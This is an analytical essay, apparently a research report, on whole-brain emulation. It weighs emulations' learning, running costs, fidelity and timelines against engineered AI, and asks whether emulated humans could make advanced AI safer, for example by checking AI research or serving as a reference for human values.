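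To learn the rules directly, a researcher would need to see the same synapse before and after an experience, along with the signals that reached it in between. But the methods that show synapses in the finest detail require dead, sliced tissue, so they can only show the synapse after the experience. Neuroscientists can stimulate living neurons in a dish and measure how their connections change, but the regular pulses they use are very different from the activity in a working brain. Recording a living brain in full isn't possible yet either. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has captured individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once.

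Timing makes this harder, because some synaptic changes last only seconds and others last for years, while new synapses form and old ones disappear. Sleep affects which changes persist, as do neuromodulators such as dopamine, which can signal that something important has just happened. Researchers have even less data on these chemicals than on spikes, and most brain models omit them. A synaptic rule that worked perfectly in a dish could therefore fail in an emulation with no equivalent of reward, stress or sleep.

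Without any plasticity, an emulated expert would be much less useful than a living one with the same knowledge. It might answer a short question well, but it would forget the beginning of a long report before it reached the end. Written notes would help only if they were very short. A language model with frozen weights has an advantage here, because it can refer back to everything in its prompt.

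A slightly wrong rule could be harder to detect. If synapses strengthened too easily, new experiences might gradually overwrite old skills. If they strengthened too slowly, the emulation would need more practice than the original person. A conversation of a few minutes might not reveal either fault. To check a month of learning, the emulation's builders would have to run it for a month, which would cost about $29 million at human speed, and repeat the run whenever they changed the rule.

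### Teaching one copy or a million

Even a very inefficient learner can be cheap to teach if it shares what it learns with enough copies. Suppose that teaching a skill costs *F*, the copies then work a total of *H* hours, and running one copy costs *r* an hour. Each hour of work costs

*F*/*H* + *r*

In an invented example, a person, an emulation and an AI model all do a specialised job equally well once trained. The person needs 500 hours to learn it, which costs $100,000 at $200 an hour, and then works for 10,000 hours before leaving. The emulation has perfect plasticity and also needs 500 hours, which costs $20 million at $40,000 an hour. An AI company spends $100 million on experts, examples and computation to teach its model the job, a thousand times the cost of teaching the person. The model then costs $50 an hour to run, about the list price of the agents that OpenAI's researchers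 use.

| Total work needed | Engineered AI, per hour | Emulation, per hour | People, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | $100,050 | $60,000 | $300 |
| 100,000 hours | $1,050 | $40,200 | $210 |
| 1 billion hours | $50.10 | $40,000 | $210 |

The last row could represent a million copies working 1,000 hours each. Teaching the AI then costs $100 per copy, or ten cents per hour of work, so its inefficient learning no longer matters. The emulation can also spread its teaching costs over copies, but its running costs are so high that this makes little difference. The emulation is cheaper than the AI only if the world needs fewer than about 2,000 hours of the work, or roughly one person's full-time job for a year.

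Learning from little data is most valuable when the cost of teaching can't be spread widely or when money can't produce the data. For example, doctors may have seen only 40 cases of a rare disease. A company may do its accounts in a way that only its own staff understand, and may not want an AI developer to train on its records. The work may also keep changing, so that the skill in the example changes every month and the AI company has to spend another $100 million each time. If people could catch up in a day, the AI would need to do the work of about 4,000 full-time staff to be cheaper than they are.

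In all these cases, though, a biological person has the same advantage as the emulation at a two-hundredth of the hourly cost. The emulation's one extra benefit is that its owners can copy it once it has learned the job, instead of teaching someone else. In the example, each copy saves the $100,000 it would cost to teach another person. But the copy costs $39,800 an hour more than a person, which uses up the saving in two and a half hours. Even if the training took 30,000 hours, as a surgeon's might, copying would save $6 million, which the higher running costs would use up in 150 hours.

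This would change if emulations became 200 times cheaper to run. An emulation would then cost $200 an hour, the same as a person, and its owners would have to teach it only once. It would be the cheapest of the three for jobs needing between about 10,000 and 670,000 hours of work, which is too many for one person but too few to repay the AI company's $100 million.

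## Which human limits would an emulation inherit, and could they be removed?

An emulation would have to become about 200 times cheaper to run to cost no more per hour than a living expert. Its owners might try to lower the cost by removing human limits that a program doesn't need. Limits that exist because brains are made of living cells disappear when a brain becomes software, but a faithful copy keeps those that come from the brain's design.

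### Limits of living tissue

An emulation would have none of the limits of a living expert who eventually dies, can be in only one place at a time and has no spare copies. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) imagine companies that host emulations and sell backups at different intervals. With a nightly backup, an emulated person whose data centre burned down would lose at most a day of memories. An emulation could move to another city by being sent as a file, although one built for one company's special chips might be hard to move to another company's chips.

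Saved states would also let the owners restart the same well-rested person every morning. Each restart would erase the previous day's tiredness, but also everything the person had learned that day. To remove only the tiredness, the owners would have to know which changes in the brain cause it and which produce the learning.

Living tissue is only part of the reason people get tired. Linssen and Koene suggest that builders may want to leave out the brain's limited oxygen supply. But sleep also affects which memories last, so an emulation that never slept might learn badly.

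Speed is another limit that could be only partly removed. A chip can carry signals much faster than a nerve fibre, but an emulation still goes through the same sequence of steps as the brain. If a chess player needs 40 steps of thought to find a move, the emulated player also needs 40, however quickly the chips compute each one.

### Limits of design

| Human limit | What engineered networks do instead |
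|---|---|
| Working memory holds only a few items | Keep the whole prompt available, often 100,000 tokens or more |
| Deliberate thought takes one slow step after another | Try many lines of reasoning side by side |
| Memories fade and change | Keep the same weights until someone retrains them |
| Each person learns alone | Pool what many copies learn |
| Adults can't add much brain tissue | Developers add parameters and train again |
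| Moods and private motives affect work | Developers train for the behaviour they want, with mixed success |
| Much of the brain runs a body | Have no body to run |

Ishikawa (2025), in *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks*, argues that these limits make faithful emulation a poor goal for AI. One of Ishikawa's examples is a network that learned in 74.7 seconds to sort photographs with 75.3% accuracy, while people take months or years to learn something comparable. This compares only learning time and leaves out that the network was trained on a large cluster of chips with more than a million labelled photographs, far more than a child needs. Limited working memory is a better example, because more experience doesn't remove the limit.

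Pooling may be the most valuable item in the table. During training, *k* copies of a network with the same weights *w* each read different text, and each works out how its weights should change. Every copy then applies the average change:

*w*(new) = *w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / *k*

The copies stay identical, and each benefits from what all of them read. Two copies of an emulated lawyer who spent a month on different cases couldn't easily do the same. Each would have grown some synapses that the other lacked, so their connections would no longer match one to one. Even where the connections did match, averaging could weaken both sets of memories. If a synapse grew stronger by ten units in one copy and didn't change in the other, averaging would keep only five of those units. Adding the changes would keep all ten, but nobody knows whether the resulting lawyer would remember both months or be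 confused about each.

Moods are hard to remove because the circuits behind them also help people decide what matters. An emulated accountant might become bored, homesick or angry about being an emulation, but turning those feelings down could make the accountant's judgement worse.

Some features of the brain are advantages. A person can learn a new job without forgetting how to read, but a network that trains only on new material tends to lose older skills. Developers can mix old material back in, but that takes more computation. Brains also keep most of their neurons silent at any moment, which saves energy. Engineered networks have partly caught up on this. DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, uses only about 5.5% of its weights for each token.

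Inactive neurons save less energy on a chip than in a brain. Ishikawa cites a comparison by Yan and colleagues between spiking networks and ordinary networks that store their numbers in a few bits. The spiking networks used less energy only when fewer than 6.4% of neurons fired at each step and the calculation took five to ten steps. A brain emulation would easily meet the firing condition, but it would take 10,000 steps for every second of thought.

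### Networks wired like a real brain

Several recent experiments have tested whether the brain's wiring itself is an advantage. Researchers take the wiring diagram of a fly, let a training algorithm choose the strengths of the connections, and compare the result with a control network with scrambled wiring. Usually they scramble it by swapping the ends of connections at random, so every neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs but connects to different neurons.

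Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, built a network from the wiring of a male fly's nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. They trained it to add whole numbers with sums up to 100 and tested it on sums it hadn't seen. In a separate task with a 100-word vocabulary, the network received signals from a fly's legs and had to match them to descriptions. For example, it had to distinguish strong pressure on the middle leg followed by weak movement of the front leg from the same events in reverse order.

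*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a fly brain's wiring to steer a simulated fly's body and measured how far the body's angle differed from its target.

| Task | Fly wiring | Scrambled wiring | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (accuracy) | 92.8% | 67.9% | not tested |
| Matching descriptions (accuracy) | 61.6% | 44.2% | 8.7% |
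| Walking in a fast turn (angle error) | 8.3° | 13.6° | 13.9° |

The fly network performed best in every comparison, and none of 20 scrambled networks matched it in a further test of the description task. The comparisons with ordinary networks are weaker evidence. Cho and colleagues' ordinary network had about as many weights as the fly network but only 5,058 units, and it scored below the 17% that random scores would give, so it had barely learned the task. In the walking experiment, all the networks learned from demonstrations by an ordinary network, so that kind of network can clearly control walking.

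The advantage may also come from something much simpler than a fly's whole wiring diagram, such as two-way connections. About 30% of the connections in Cho and colleagues' fly network are matched by one running the other way, compared with about 0.5% in the scrambled versions. If two-way connections explain the result, an engineer can add them to a network without scanning a brain.

Vision experiments gave a less favorable result. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, connected a model of the fly's eye to its brain wiring and trained the network to tell circles from stars. It was right 64% of the time, while freely rewired networks reached 70%. The rewired networks still did better after the researchers deleted enough connections to match the fly's total wiring length. The fly's wiring did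 better only when the rewired networks also had to keep its mix of short and long connections.

Long nerve fibres take up space and energy, so a fly benefits from having few of them. A simulated connection takes the same memory whether the original was long or short, though some connections have to cross between chips. An emulation of the fly's brain would therefore inherit a limit on long connections that its hardware may not need.

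### When the comparison favours the brain

Researchers have to choose the settings that a wiring diagram leaves out, such as how easily each neuron fires. If they choose ones that make the real wiring work, the scrambled wiring starts at a disadvantage. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, derived the size of this bias for a simple case. Suppose two wirings are equally good on average, their scores follow a bell curve as the settings vary, and a researcher keeps only the settings at which the real wiring scores well. The real wiring will then seem better by

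*σ* × (1 − *ρ*) × *λ*

Here *σ* is the spread of the scores, *ρ* is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and *λ* grows as the researcher keeps a smaller share of the settings. If *σ* is 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.5, keeping the best half of the settings creates a false advantage of 0.04, and keeping the best tenth creates one of 0.09.

Real comparisons can be wrong by as much. In Liu's model of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning smells, one part of the real wiring gave accuracy 0.09 higher than a shuffled version. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from living flies, the real wiring gave accuracy 0.09 lower. At the most realistic value of the most important setting, the model with the real wiring couldn't learn the smells at all. Living flies can, so the model must be wrong.

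Liu also tested a mirror image of the fly's visual wiring, which should work about as well as the original. With settings trained on the original, the mirrored network did worse than a spatially scrambled one in all 50 models. Regardless of how Liu chose the settings, though, keeping reward and punishment signals separate improved learning, and the fly's internal compass needed its real layout to hold a heading.

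Training can favour the real wiring in the same way. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) first started the fly network and a random one from connection strengths suited to the fly's wiring. After five training steps, the fly network's error was 0.51 and the random network's was 0.70. The difference disappeared when both started from the same random strengths. Dhiman trained them for at most ten steps, so a difference might appear with longer training. Cho and colleagues avoided this problem by starting each one from random strengths, but they used the same training settings for all the networks, so some of the bias that Liu describes could remain.

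Evidence from human brains is coarser. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, built small networks from scans of the connections between 83 regions of adult brains. They trained only a simple program that read the networks' activity. The human wiring did better than scrambled versions, but 28% to 75% of the advantage came from which connections were strong, and the rest from which regions were connected. Wiring had a large effect in networks based on newborns' brains, but an artificial network with mostly local links and a few shortcuts did as well or better.

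Some evidence supports copying more of the brain than its wiring. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) reports that networks with several features of the cortex learned better and divided more clearly into modules. But good performance doesn't mean that a network works like the animal's nervous system. According to The Transmitter's *digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington attached a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained the combination to walk. Brunton posted the work two weeks after the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly.

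Even the favourable results do little to support the case for emulation. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, training replaced the strengths of all the fly's synapses, which erased anything the fly had learned. The result is an engineered network that uses the fly's wiring pattern. If such patterns prove useful at larger scales, AI developers can copy them without copying a person.

### The hardware lottery

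A network can learn well but run inefficiently. In Cho and colleagues' fly network, fewer than one in a thousand possible connections exist, and AI chips handle such sparse networks poorly. Jin and colleagues' fly-wired controller steered better than an ordinary network but took longer per step and used more memory.

Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* describes this problem. An idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had the main training method by the 1980s but lacked the hardware to use it well, and progress came quickly once they adopted graphics chips designed for video games. In one of Hooker's examples, a 2012 system used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, and a year later researchers could do the same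 job with a handful of graphics chips.

Comparing a brain's methods with a language model's on an H100 therefore favors the language model. Manufacturers built the chip to multiply dense blocks of numbers, and the success of language models pays for more chips of the same kind. Ishikawa mentions a server from Etched that is built only for transformers. Before its release, Etched estimated that the server's eight chips would match 160 H100s. If brain simulation had attracted as much money, some other chip might have made emulations look much better.

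This is a good reason not to conclude that the brain's algorithms are worse. It matters less for what an emulation could do in practice, because its owners would have to use existing chips or pay to develop new ones.

### Running faster

If the chips have spare capacity, the owners can run the emulation faster without changing the mind. Linssen and Koene call this almost trivial given enough computing power, but on 20,000 H100s, the time it takes to fetch data would probably limit an emulation to between one and three times human speed. An hour of thought would cost about $13,000 at three times human speed, compared with $40,000 at human speed.

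The builders can easily check this by feeding the same recorded sights and sounds to a fast run and a slow run, then comparing the two brains step by step. Apart from rounding errors, they should match.

Doubling the time each simulation step covers roughly halves the computation, but Linssen and Koene warn that steps that are too long make neurons fire together when they shouldn't. The faster run would then no longer match the slower one, and the emulated person might think differently.

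Even a perfect speed-up could change the person over time. At three times human speed, a one-hour meeting with biological colleagues would feel three hours long, and the emulation would age three years for every year they did.

### Pruning weak synapses

Pruning saves memory, the resource the emulation needs most. Deleting about 40% of the synapses would cut the number of chips from about 44,000 to 25,000. The central cost estimate of $40,000 an hour already includes this reduction, with the number of chips rounded down to 20,000.

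AI developers also prune their networks, but they can train them again afterwards. In *Model Connectomes* (2025), a language model that kept only 25% of its weights learned more from a small dataset than a full-sized model did. Its pattern of connections came from repeatedly pruning another language model, not from a brain. A model with a random pattern did much worse than either, so it matters which connections are kept. An emulation's builders have no record of the person's life to use for retraining a pruned brain. They could only train it to behave like the unpruned emulation.

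Researchers could check a pruned emulation by running it and an unpruned copy on the same inputs. General tests of reasoning or language might show no difference even if some memories were lost. Linssen and Koene point out that if software misses synapses while tracing a brain scan, memories could be erased or distorted, as in amnesia for events before an injury. Deliberately pruning synapses could have the same effect. If pruning erased one memory in a thousand, a test of 100 randomly chosen memories would miss the loss about 90% of the time.

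Using fewer bits for each synapse is less disruptive because it keeps every connection, only with less precision. Some brain models already use eight bits or fewer. But small errors could still add up across trillions of synapses.

### Distilling the emulation

Distillation could save far more than pruning. The builders would run the full emulation, record what it does, and train a smaller network to do the same. At one byte for each synapse in the original brain, the smaller network would need about 2,100 H100s and cost $4,200 an hour. To match a living expert's $200 an hour, it would have to fit on 100 H100s, with one byte for about every 21 synapses. With fixed weights, a distilled network could also serve many users at once, as language models do, but it would stop learning.

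How well this works depends on what the builders can record. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, they could train a separate network for each region to reproduce the signals leaving it. Every second of emulation would then provide billions of spikes to learn from. If the regions are too entangled for that, a network would have to learn from what the emulated person says and does, and a second of speech contains only two or three words.

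A few seconds of behaviour should be much easier to distil than years of changing belief, partly because examples are so much cheaper. A thousand five-second clips take about 83 minutes to record and cost $56,000 at $40,000 an hour. A thousand examples of how the person changes over a year would cost about $350 billion. Running the thousand years in parallel would shorten the wait, but it would take 20 million H100s, half of the world's forecast stock for the end of 2026. Collecting these examples would also put someone through a thousand years of experience to produce training data.

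Short clips can't replace the long ones, because they leave out most of what causes a belief to change. Suppose a woman trusts her business partner. She will almost certainly still trust him five seconds from now, and a network can predict this without modelling the reasons for her trust. Over two years she may notice a missing receipt, hear a rumour and see him lie to a customer. Whether she then stops trusting him depends on which events she remembers, how she felt about them and how each one affected her view of the next. Her synapses barely change during any single clip, so the clips contain little information about these slow effects.

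Small errors also accumulate. If a distilled network responded correctly in 99.99% of five-second intervals, it would have about a 32% chance of getting through a 16-hour day without a mistake. Some mistakes would be harmless, but others would change the course of the person's life.

The distilled version shouldn't be expected to match the original emulation exactly over years, since two runs of the original would also drift apart. A fairer test would be to run the original many times from the same starting point and measure how widely its later beliefs vary. The distilled version passes if its beliefs vary in the same way. But this test requires the years of computationally intensive emulation that distillation was supposed to avoid.

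### Enlarging and editing the brain

Editing an emulation could remove some of the limits that pruning and distillation leave in place. Linssen and Koene imagine replacing every neuron of one type with a simpler or more detailed version, one region at a time, while the emulation runs. An emulated lawyer might use a simpler visual system during a phone call, then switch back to the detailed one to read a contract.

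Working memory would be an obvious target. Linssen and Koene describe a common variant of the COMT gene that people with better working memory tend to have. The gene controls an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain, and more dopamine there is associated with better memory. An emulation's builders might imitate the variant by removing simulated dopamine more slowly, but only if the emulation included dopamine, which the reference models leave out. Big improvements would probably need many changes at once, because geneticists have linked hundreds of places in the genome to intelligence scores, and each has a tiny effect.

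Adding neurons to an emulation is harder than adding parameters to a language model. An AI developer can train the larger model from the beginning, but the new neurons would have no useful connections at first. The person would have to learn to use them through experience, which would cost about $29 million a month. The larger brain would also need more chips.

Removing tissue that runs the body would save little hardware. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, so cutting it out would remove most of the arithmetic. But judging by Yamazaki and colleagues' simulation, it has only about 3% of the synapses, so the emulation would need almost as many chips as before. Removing it might also harm the person, because damage to the cerebellum can affect language and planning as well as movement.

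Edits are especially hard to check because researchers have no example of what the same person would be like with, say, twice the working memory, whereas they can compare a pruned emulation with the unpruned one. They could confirm that the edited emulation remembers longer lists of numbers. But if she seemed less loyal or more reckless, it would be much harder to tell whether the edit had made her so or she had simply thought of something new.

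### How faithful does a copy have to be?

The main reason to run an emulation, even if it is less efficient than an AI, is that it copies a particular human mind. Except for simply running it faster, every way of making it as efficient as an AI gives more reason to doubt that it is still a good copy. A smaller network distilled from an emulation might not be an emulation at all under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, because it could produce the same behaviour from different internal causes.

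Linssen and Koene would reply that no model is perfect and that the right level of detail depends on the model's purpose. A weather model can leave out most of the atmosphere and still give good forecasts. They define fidelity as how closely the copy's behaviour matches the original person's, and propose measuring it with a large set of tests. Some would compare patterns of firing in the simulated brain with those in a living one. Others would use standard psychological tasks, such as naming the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green, and questions about the person's memories and profession.

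In a test of fidelity, the emulation should match the original person's scores, not exceed them. If the person has dyslexia, the emulation should have it too, and a cure would count as an error. Linssen and Koene also suggest testing soon after the upload, because losing a biological body could change anyone's personality and goals. A difference that appeared a year later might come from a faulty model or from the experience of being an emulation.

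They call such tests necessary but not sufficient, and the field is still far from agreeing on them. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria as one of its main problems. They want tests to measure behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate disturbances, as well as how well a model predicts brain activity. A model that reproduces someone's ordinary day might react differently from the person to a drug or a shock.

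An imperfect emulation would be enough for many purposes. Doctors might use a model of a patient's brain to compare treatments for seizures, even if the model couldn't hold a conversation. A family might value talking to an emulated grandfather even if he remembered only most of his life and tired after an hour. An engineered AI couldn't easily replace either emulation without data from the same brain.

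The reply is weaker for ordinary professional work. An emulated tax adviser with damaged childhood memories could still give good advice, but an engineered AI can compete for the job if the client needs only the advice. Cheaper emulations could also be worse for the emulated people, since Linssen and Koene warn that low fidelity might cause mental disorders, including new ones.

Partial fidelity is riskiest when the owners want the emulation for its character. Someone who appoints an emulated friend to manage a family trust for 30 years needs to know how the friend will respond to temptation, grief and new evidence. A distilled copy might pass every test in its first week but develop different goals from the original friend over the next ten years.

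## What does a capability gap do to safety plans built on emulated humans?

Some people want to emulate humans to make advanced AI safer. They worry that an AI far more capable than people could do enormous harm if it pursued the wrong goals, and nobody knows how to guarantee that it will pursue the right ones. An emulated person would at least start with a human's values. Several plans build on this idea, but they need very different amounts of work from the emulations, so a 10-fold or 1,000-fold disadvantage per chip-hour would ruin some of them and hardly affect others. The larger figure is realistic for work that AI can already do. On a software task that takes an expert 12 hours, an emulated expert would cost about 1,600 times as much as an AI agent.

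### Building emulations first

Eth argues that the world would be safer if emulations arrived before human-level engineered AI. He expects a correctly built emulation to be fairly safe even without much safety research, because it would inherit compassion and other human values. Brains tolerate small faults, and psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies. A dangerous emulation would also be less of a threat than a dangerous AI, since billions of minds with human abilities already exist and none has taken over the world.

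The emulations would then design the engineered AI. Eth hopes they would do this more safely than biological researchers, because they could think faster and improve themselves, and because the public would want to copy unusually ethical people. He concedes that this last advantage could disappear if employers chose whom to copy, since they would pick the most profitable people.

Eth reports that Nick Bostrom leans against building emulations first. Bostrom's reasoning is that engineered AI will eventually be the more powerful technology, so the world has to survive its arrival in any case, and emulations would add another risky transition. Eth replies that the arrival of engineered AI is by far the greater danger, so a smaller extra risk is worth taking if it makes that arrival safer.

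Until capable AI exists, the emulations only need to outperform biological researchers. Even that is harder than Eth assumed. He cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think 1,000 times faster than people, but 20,000 H100s would probably allow only one to three times human speed.

The gap matters as soon as anyone else builds AI. If AI does *G* times as much work per chip-hour, a rival can match emulations running on all the world's other chips with a share of only

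1 / (1 + *G*)

That is 9% of the chips for a 10-fold gap and 0.1% for a 1,000-fold gap. The smaller share is 40,000 of the 40 million H100-equivalents forecast for the end of 2026, which is less than half of xAI's Colossus cluster. Since the emulations couldn't protect their lead by working harder, someone would have to stop every large data centre in the world from running a rival AI.

### Copying trusted researchers

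A more common proposal is to copy a few trusted people and have them do safety research during the most dangerous period. A hundred emulated researchers would need 2 million H100s and cost about $35 billion a year. If they could work around the clock, they would do the work of 420 full-time people, whom a company could hire for about $175 million a year.

If making AI safe takes as much work as AI could do on 10% of the world's chips, emulations with a 10-fold disadvantage would need all the chips to do it. With a 1,000-fold disadvantage, they would need 100 times as many chips as exist.

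The plan survives better if AI does most of the research and emulations only check it. If each hour's worth of AI work needs *c* hours of checking, the emulations take up this share of the chips:

*Gc* / (1 + *Gc*)

| Checking needed | Chips for emulations, 10-fold gap | Chips for emulations, 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour per 100 hours of AI work | 9% | 91% |
| 1 hour per 1,000 hours | 1% | 50% |
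| 1 hour per 100,000 hours | 0.01% | 1% |

Whether an hour of checking is enough for 100,000 hours of work depends on the kind of work. A computer can check a formal proof without any trusted person, but a person judging whether a research direction is sensible may need to follow much of the reasoning. Biological people could do the same checking at a two-hundredth of the price, so emulations would help only if the few people with the right judgement had no time left for it.

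Another version uses many short-lived copies, which wouldn't need long-term memory. Each copy starts from the same saved state, works on one piece of a problem and passes its notes to other copies. In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, a supporter saw more than a 20% chance that suitably organised copies lasting six months each could get the world out of danger within five years. A critic of emulation research doubted that copies lasting two minutes or even half an hour could do it, but found it somewhat plausible with five to ten hours and thought a month would probably be enough.

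Short-lived copies waste a lot of time on preparation. If a copy lasts ten hours and spends eight of them reading the notes, it costs $400,000 and does two hours of useful work. Its owners could save its state after the reading and start later copies from there, but only while the notes stay the same. The critic also suggested this, but still guessed that such a system might use 100 or even 10,000 times as much computation as having people do the work normally. This would add to any gap between emulations and AI.

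### Enhancing an emulation

The most ambitious plan is to make an emulated person steadily more intelligent, until they are capable enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. That person would become a superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human's.

This plan needs emulations to keep pace with the best rival AI. Suppose that AI's work per chip-hour doubles every 8 months and that enhancement doubles the emulation's every 4. An emulation that starts 10-fold behind catches up after

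log₂(10) / (1/4 − 1/8) ≈ 27 months

Emulated humans that start 1,000-fold behind engineered AI need 80 months, or nearly seven years, to catch up. They never catch up if enhancement is no faster than ordinary AI progress.

Four months per doubling is optimistic, because the builders would have to check after each change that the person still had the same values. A month of observation at human speed costs $29 million and takes a quarter of the time available. Eth also expects emulations to improve more slowly than engineered AI, because the brain is messy and its structure limits what anyone can change. He counts this as a safety advantage, since people would have more time to stop a dangerous emulation, but it is a handicap in a race. Enhancement could therefore work only if rivals agreed to stop or somebody forced them to.

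### Consulting an emulation about values

An emulation could instead serve as a reference for human values. Developers would ask it difficult questions while designing an AI, or study how its brain reaches a moral judgement. An emulated person who answered questions for 1,000 hours a year would cost $40 million, and a panel of 100 people would cost $4 billion. A 10-fold disadvantage against AI makes no difference to this plan, and even a 1,000-fold one makes very little, because the developers want human answers and don't need many. An emulation without plasticity might be enough for questions that take a minute or two.

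Researchers can study human values by interviewing living people, without destroying their brains, and language models have also learned a great deal about those values from human writing. Emulations would make the interviews repeatable. Researchers could put the same dilemma to the same person in 100 different wordings, restoring the saved state each time so that the person didn't remember the earlier ones. At five minutes per answer, this would cost about $330,000. It would show how much someone's stated values depend on the wording, which an interviewer can't test cleanly on a person who remembers the last question.

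A reference emulation would be most valuable for finding out what people would believe after years of careful reflection. But the emulation would need working plasticity and years of running time, and nobody would know what the right result looked like.

Eth proposes a use that needs much more output. An AI can learn values from people's feedback on its behaviour, and fast emulations could supply more feedback than biological people. But at current estimates, a million five-minute judgements would cost $3.3 billion from emulations, compared with $17 million from people paid $200 an hour.

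He also describes connecting an AI to a human brain that would act as its limbic system, which is involved in emotion and motivation. The AI would carry out the brain's wishes. Connecting it to a virtual brain should be easier than connecting it to a living one, but the AI would have to wait for the brain to react, and rivals that didn't wait would be faster.

### When would emulations arrive?

Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years for about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that costs could be ten times as high, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could push human emulation into the 2090s.

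Even the central forecast depends on prices falling a long way. Checking the traced wiring of a rodent's brain costs about $1,000 per neuron. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the whole process would have to cost about one cent per neuron. Schons expects software to take over most of the checking soon, and a Google program has already cut the human work by a factor of about 80. But he extrapolates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices.

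Whose brain is emulated also matters for most safety plans. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would be generic humans without any particular person's memories or personality. Nobody could copy a trusted researcher this way, and a generic person would have no track record. Schons took up the subject mainly to reduce the risks of AI, but he is now less certain that emulation would help, because AI is developing so quickly.

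Recent work on brains suggests a similar pace. Eon Systems' simulated fly, shown in March 2026, can walk and groom but can't form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that will take scientists five years to collect. But Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss data for 2026 that the pace of AI progress can change within months.

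Advanced AI might make emulation possible sooner. The 2026 memo that estimates an emulation would need 20,000 H100s also estimates that building one would still take about a year or more after AGI arrives. Scientists would have to work out how neurons change over time, test the method on a mouse, and then scan a human. They could do this in six months only if everything worked the first time and somebody spent about $10 billion on equipment.

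Most of the remaining delay is physical. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature. A human brain divides into about 1.2 million cubic-millimetre blocks, each of which needs four to five days of chemical treatment and imaging. Finishing in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and the world makes a few hundred comparable ones annually. Finishing in three months would take about 64,000. Scanning also destroys the brain, so a team that later found it had missed an important molecule would have to start again with another person.

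Schons doubts that AI would speed things up this much, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps and requires skills learned in the lab. The memo's schedule is plausible only if AI can design the experiments, run the robots and get nearly everything right. An AI that can do all that is already very powerful, and its developers would have to trust it to build the emulations before they could help make AI trustworthy.

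### A halt to AI development

Emulations could still arrive in time if governments and companies agreed to stop developing AI. The memo treats this as the best case for funding emulation research now and tries to calculate how much the research would be worth.

Suppose a halt has the same chance *h* of collapsing in any month. The chance that it lasts *t* months is then e^(−*ht*). If emulations take *T* months to build and earlier research saves *D* of them, the saving matters only if the halt would have collapsed during those *D* months. The probability of this is about

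*h* × *D* × e^(−*hT*)

A very stable halt would last until the emulations were ready anyway, and a very unstable one would collapse long before. The benefit is greatest when *h* = 1/*T*, so that the average halt lasts exactly as long as the building takes. It then equals *D*/(e*T*). The memo estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months out of 12:

0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

| Average length of a halt | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Benefit of saving 0.3 months |
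|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 3 years | 72% | 0.6% |
| 8 years | 88% | 0.3% |

Since nobody can arrange for a halt to have the ideal length, the memo uses 0.3%. It then gives a 1% chance that such a halt happens and that emulations are useful during it, and supposes that their arriving in time would reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying these gives

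0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 3 × 10⁻⁶

So $100 million would lower the risk by 0.0003 percentage points. Every number in the calculation is a guess, and some are easier to defend than others.

The saving of 0.3 months looks low. The memo argues that the slowest step is learning how neurons change, and that researchers can't usefully start on it without something close to AGI. But its appendix estimates that a million laboratory measurements of these changes would cost about $100 million and take roughly a year. If a million were enough and researchers chose the right ones, the measurements could save several months. Saving three months would raise the maximum benefit to about 9%. However, an advanced AI might design much better experiments and discard most of the old data.

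The maximum benefit is *D*/*T* divided by 2.718, so it depends only on the ratio of time saved to build time. If building took two years and the research still saved 0.3 months, the maximum would fall to 0.5%. Research that did a tenth of the job in advance would be worth up to 3.7%, whether the job took one year or ten, but a ten-year job would need a halt of about ten years.

In late 2026, AI companies proposed much shorter or weaker restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Saving 0.3 months out of 12 helps only if a fixed-length halt ends between month 11.7 and month 12, and a 90-day pause ends far too early. Four such pauses would add up to a year, but AI would have advanced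 by several models between them.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not go beyond a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by finding a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but thinks loss has drawbacks as a limit. Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. This lowers their loss per token, so a simple comparison would make them look closer to a limit than OpenAI's.

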